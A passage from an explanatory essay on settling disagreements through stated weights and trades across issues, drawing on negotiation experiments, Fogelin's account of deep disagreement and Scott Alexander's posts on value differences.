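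The councillors can also express the points as a trade. If every minute is worth the same, Adams would give up to 4 minutes a journey to keep the wood, while Baker would give up to 42. This is clearer than "Baker cares more about nature", and it can suggest new options. Suppose an engineer finds a route round the wood that costs the same as the bypass and saves eleven minutes. Adams would prefer it to the original bypass, because it keeps the wood and saves only one minute less. Baker would slightly prefer it to no road at all, because Baker values the money at about 10 minutes. The councillors still have very different priorities, but they can vote the same way, much as the two sides in Denver could accept the same bullet.

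Swing weighting reduces one error but not all of them. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people gave a criterion more total weight when the researchers split it into parts. A council that listed "birds", "trees" and "footpaths" separately might therefore favour the wood more than one that listed only "woodland". People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, so it helps to ask the same questions again later. Research of this kind concerns how well the method measures weights, not whether people who compare their weights then agree.

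### Trade across issues

Different priorities can make agreement easier when there is more than one issue. Suppose Clark and Davis are negotiating over two issues, X and Y. Getting everything they want on X is worth 60 points to Clark and 20 to Davis. On Y, it is worth 20 to Clark and 60 to Davis.

| Agreement | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 30 + 10 = 40 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
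| Clark gets X and Davis gets Y | 60 | 60 |

Clark and Davis both do better by trading than by splitting both issues, even though splitting looks fair. If X and Y had each been worth 40 to both of them, trading would have given each person 40, the same as splitting, so the whole gain comes from the difference in their priorities. Neither has to persuade the other of anything. They also don't need to know whether one of Clark's points is worth as much as one of Davis's, because each does better by their own standards.

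People often miss such trades. In experiments that the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie published in 1990, pairs of people negotiated over several issues at once. Each person saw privately how many points each outcome was worth to them. When asked to estimate the other person's points, most assumed at the start that their interests were directly opposed. Those who corrected this assumption early earned more. In 1996 Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments that included issues on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Negotiators failed to realise this about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they settled for something that both liked less.

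These controlled experiments provide the best evidence for any of the five steps. But the researchers told participants how many points each outcome was worth. People outside the laboratory have to work out for themselves what trade-offs they would accept, which is a reason to ask about weights before trading.

The councillors could trade if the council were also deciding another issue. With the original options, building the bypass raises Adams's total by 2.3 points and lowers Baker's by 4.0. Suppose the council also plans to sell a larger wood to a developer, and stopping the sale would raise Baker's total by 5 and lower Adams's by 1. If the council builds the bypass and keeps the larger wood, Adams gains 1.3 overall and Baker gains 1.0.

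Some people will not trade away certain values. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something they held sacred, such as land or a right of return. Those who refused to compromise on these values became more hostile to a deal when money was added, but objected less when the other side also made a painful symbolic concession. So people with absolute commitments may accept an exchange, but the wrong kind of offer may insult them.

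### When there is too little common ground

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin doubted that argument can always begin from common ground. He thought that argument needs shared beliefs, preferences and ways of settling disagreements. Even an argument about errands relies on these. If one person wants to pick up the fish last and another wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt, they can argue because both prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, and both know the local roads. In a *deep disagreement*, people differ about the principles that normally lie in the background, and Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure can resolve it.

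Fogelin gives the example of affirmative action quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another and the wronged group has a claim to redress. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups, or only individuals, can have moral claims. Haaland and Roth's experiments fit this account, since correcting Americans' beliefs about discrimination in hiring hardly changed their views on preferences for black candidates.

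In *Deep Disagreements*, Aikin and Talisse set out Fogelin's argument that people in deep disagreements cannot argue successfully, because successful argument requires a shared background of beliefs, values and procedures, which they lack. But Fogelin's own examples don't fit the claim that they have no shared background. He says that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree on the biology and even on the sanctity of human life. They lack a shared way to settle whether a foetus has the same moral status as an adult. So people can share enough to argue productively even if they can't resolve their disagreement.

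Other philosophers have disputed how deep such disagreements are. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agreed that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but suggested that they may depend on a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs. If so, the parties may agree on nearly everything else. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, reports that Richard Feldman and several others deny that background principles are unusually hard to argue about.

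Fogelin did not think deep disagreements need be common, and he added in a closing note that they can also come from "differences in preference scales", which are differences in priorities. If he is right about quotas, the two sides won't find a factual double crux. They could still say what trade-offs they would make, and might find a policy both accept, such as wider advertising of jobs. Abortion is harder, because people who think it is killing can't easily accept something in exchange for allowing it.

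### When people give up too soon

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander worries instead that people decide too quickly that they have different values. In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, he considers the argument over foreign aid between people who say that a country should look after only its own citizens and people who say that it should treat foreigners exactly the same. Alexander thinks that almost nobody follows either principle, and that most people are somewhere on a continuum between them, with some of both instincts. He has never heard anyone who wants equal treatment seriously propose moving most of the budget for Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, to clinics in Africa, where the money would go further. And some of those who would help only their own citizens have given money to foreign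 countries after natural disasters. When the American government sent help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami, he heard nobody say that the money would be better spent at home.

Alexander also argues that people's stated values change. By his account, half of the American liberals who claimed they couldn't comprehend opposition to immigration had been against it themselves ten years earlier. He admits the poll behind this asked about immigrants' hard work and talents, a factual question, but he expects questions about values would show the same change. He thinks people changed their minds because it had become politically convenient, not because of anything they learned in a philosophy class. If he is right, this is good evidence that stated values can change, but not that argument changes them.

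His example of a real difference in values suggests that argument sometimes fails to resolve one. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political question, but she thought it morally good to create extra happy people and he did not. They debated this about a dozen times and came to understand each other a little better, but got no closer to agreement. *Beware frictions from altruistic value differences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts that value differences will persist among people who are all trying to help others.

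The five steps can accommodate much of Alexander's objection. Weights are a matter of degree, so people can give them without declaring themselves nationalists or cosmopolitans. A later blog post, Mistakes Were Made's *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, similarly sums up Alexander's conclusion as the claim that value differences are "continuous". The steps also have people search for a factual crux before they give weights, and the objection is a good reason to search again if new evidence appears. In a follow-up, Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), Alexander treats values as rules of thumb for questions too complicated to work out. Two people's different weights could then reflect old factual beliefs that neither remembers adopting.

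### When stated priorities are not the real ones

People may also misreport their priorities without meaning to. Alexander imagines two men who care more about their wives than about strangers and who give a little money to Africa. One says that we should help everyone equally and treats his devotion to his wife as an exception, while the other says that we should help those closest to us and treats the donation as an exception. They behave the same way but state opposite principles. If asked about particular trade-offs, they should give similar answers, so such questions are a better guide to people's priorities than statements of principle.

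Other people misreport their priorities deliberately. Terence Dungworth showed in a thesis on game theory that a player can sometimes gain by signalling false preferences, though the deception can also backfire. Suppose Clark, who cares mostly about X, pretends that losing Y would be a great sacrifice and insists on keeping a fifth of it along with all of X. Clark then gets 60 + 4 = 64 points and Davis gets 48. Davis may well accept, since 48 is better than the 40 from splitting both issues. But if Davis also pretends to care equally about both, neither will see anything to trade and they will end up with 40 each. The council's plan to sell the larger wood could be a similar bluff. If nobody meant to sell it until Baker objected to the road, Baker has made a concession and gained nothing from it.

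People's choices are harder to fake than their statements. Suppose Clark offers Davis two packages, each worth 60 points to Clark. In the first, Clark gets all of X and none of Y. In the second, Clark gets five-sixths of X and half of Y. The first leaves Davis all of Y and is worth 60 to Davis, while the second is worth about 33, so Davis can hide a preference for Y only by giving up about 27 points. Choices usually can't show whether people differ in their beliefs or their values, but this is less of a problem once the parties have settled the facts. Honesty may also be less of a disadvantage than people fear. In experiments that Thompson published in 1991, negotiators who revealed their priorities reached better joint agreements and did not earn significantly less than the people they were negotiating with.

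### When early agreement hides the conflict

Starting with points of agreement can make people think they agree more than they do. Chalmers notes that agreement, like disagreement, can be verbal, as when two people accept the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about religion in an essay on Read the Sequences. People of different faiths may seem united by a belief in God until they have to describe what they believe in without using the word "God". If Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca were right that people agree on values such as justice only while these stay vague, the points of agreement that are easiest to list may be the least useful.

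Seeking agreement first can also put pressure on the weaker side. Phyllis Lassner, who taught Rapoport's and Rogers's approach to women students, reported in 1990 that one hated it because women "have a right to be angry". Others doubted that opponents such as anti-gay campaigners could recognise them as equals. Someone who must begin by stating an opponent's view sympathetically may never get to their own complaint, especially if the opponent doesn't do the same.

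The parties can partly guard against this by testing their agreements as strictly as their disagreements. They can restate each shared claim without its key word and see whether both still accept it, and they can write down what each would like to change as well as what they share. The questions about trades also help because they are hard to answer vaguely. Adams and Baker could both sign a statement that the town should protect its woodland, but they would learn almost nothing from it without knowing that one would give up 4 minutes for the wood and the other 42.
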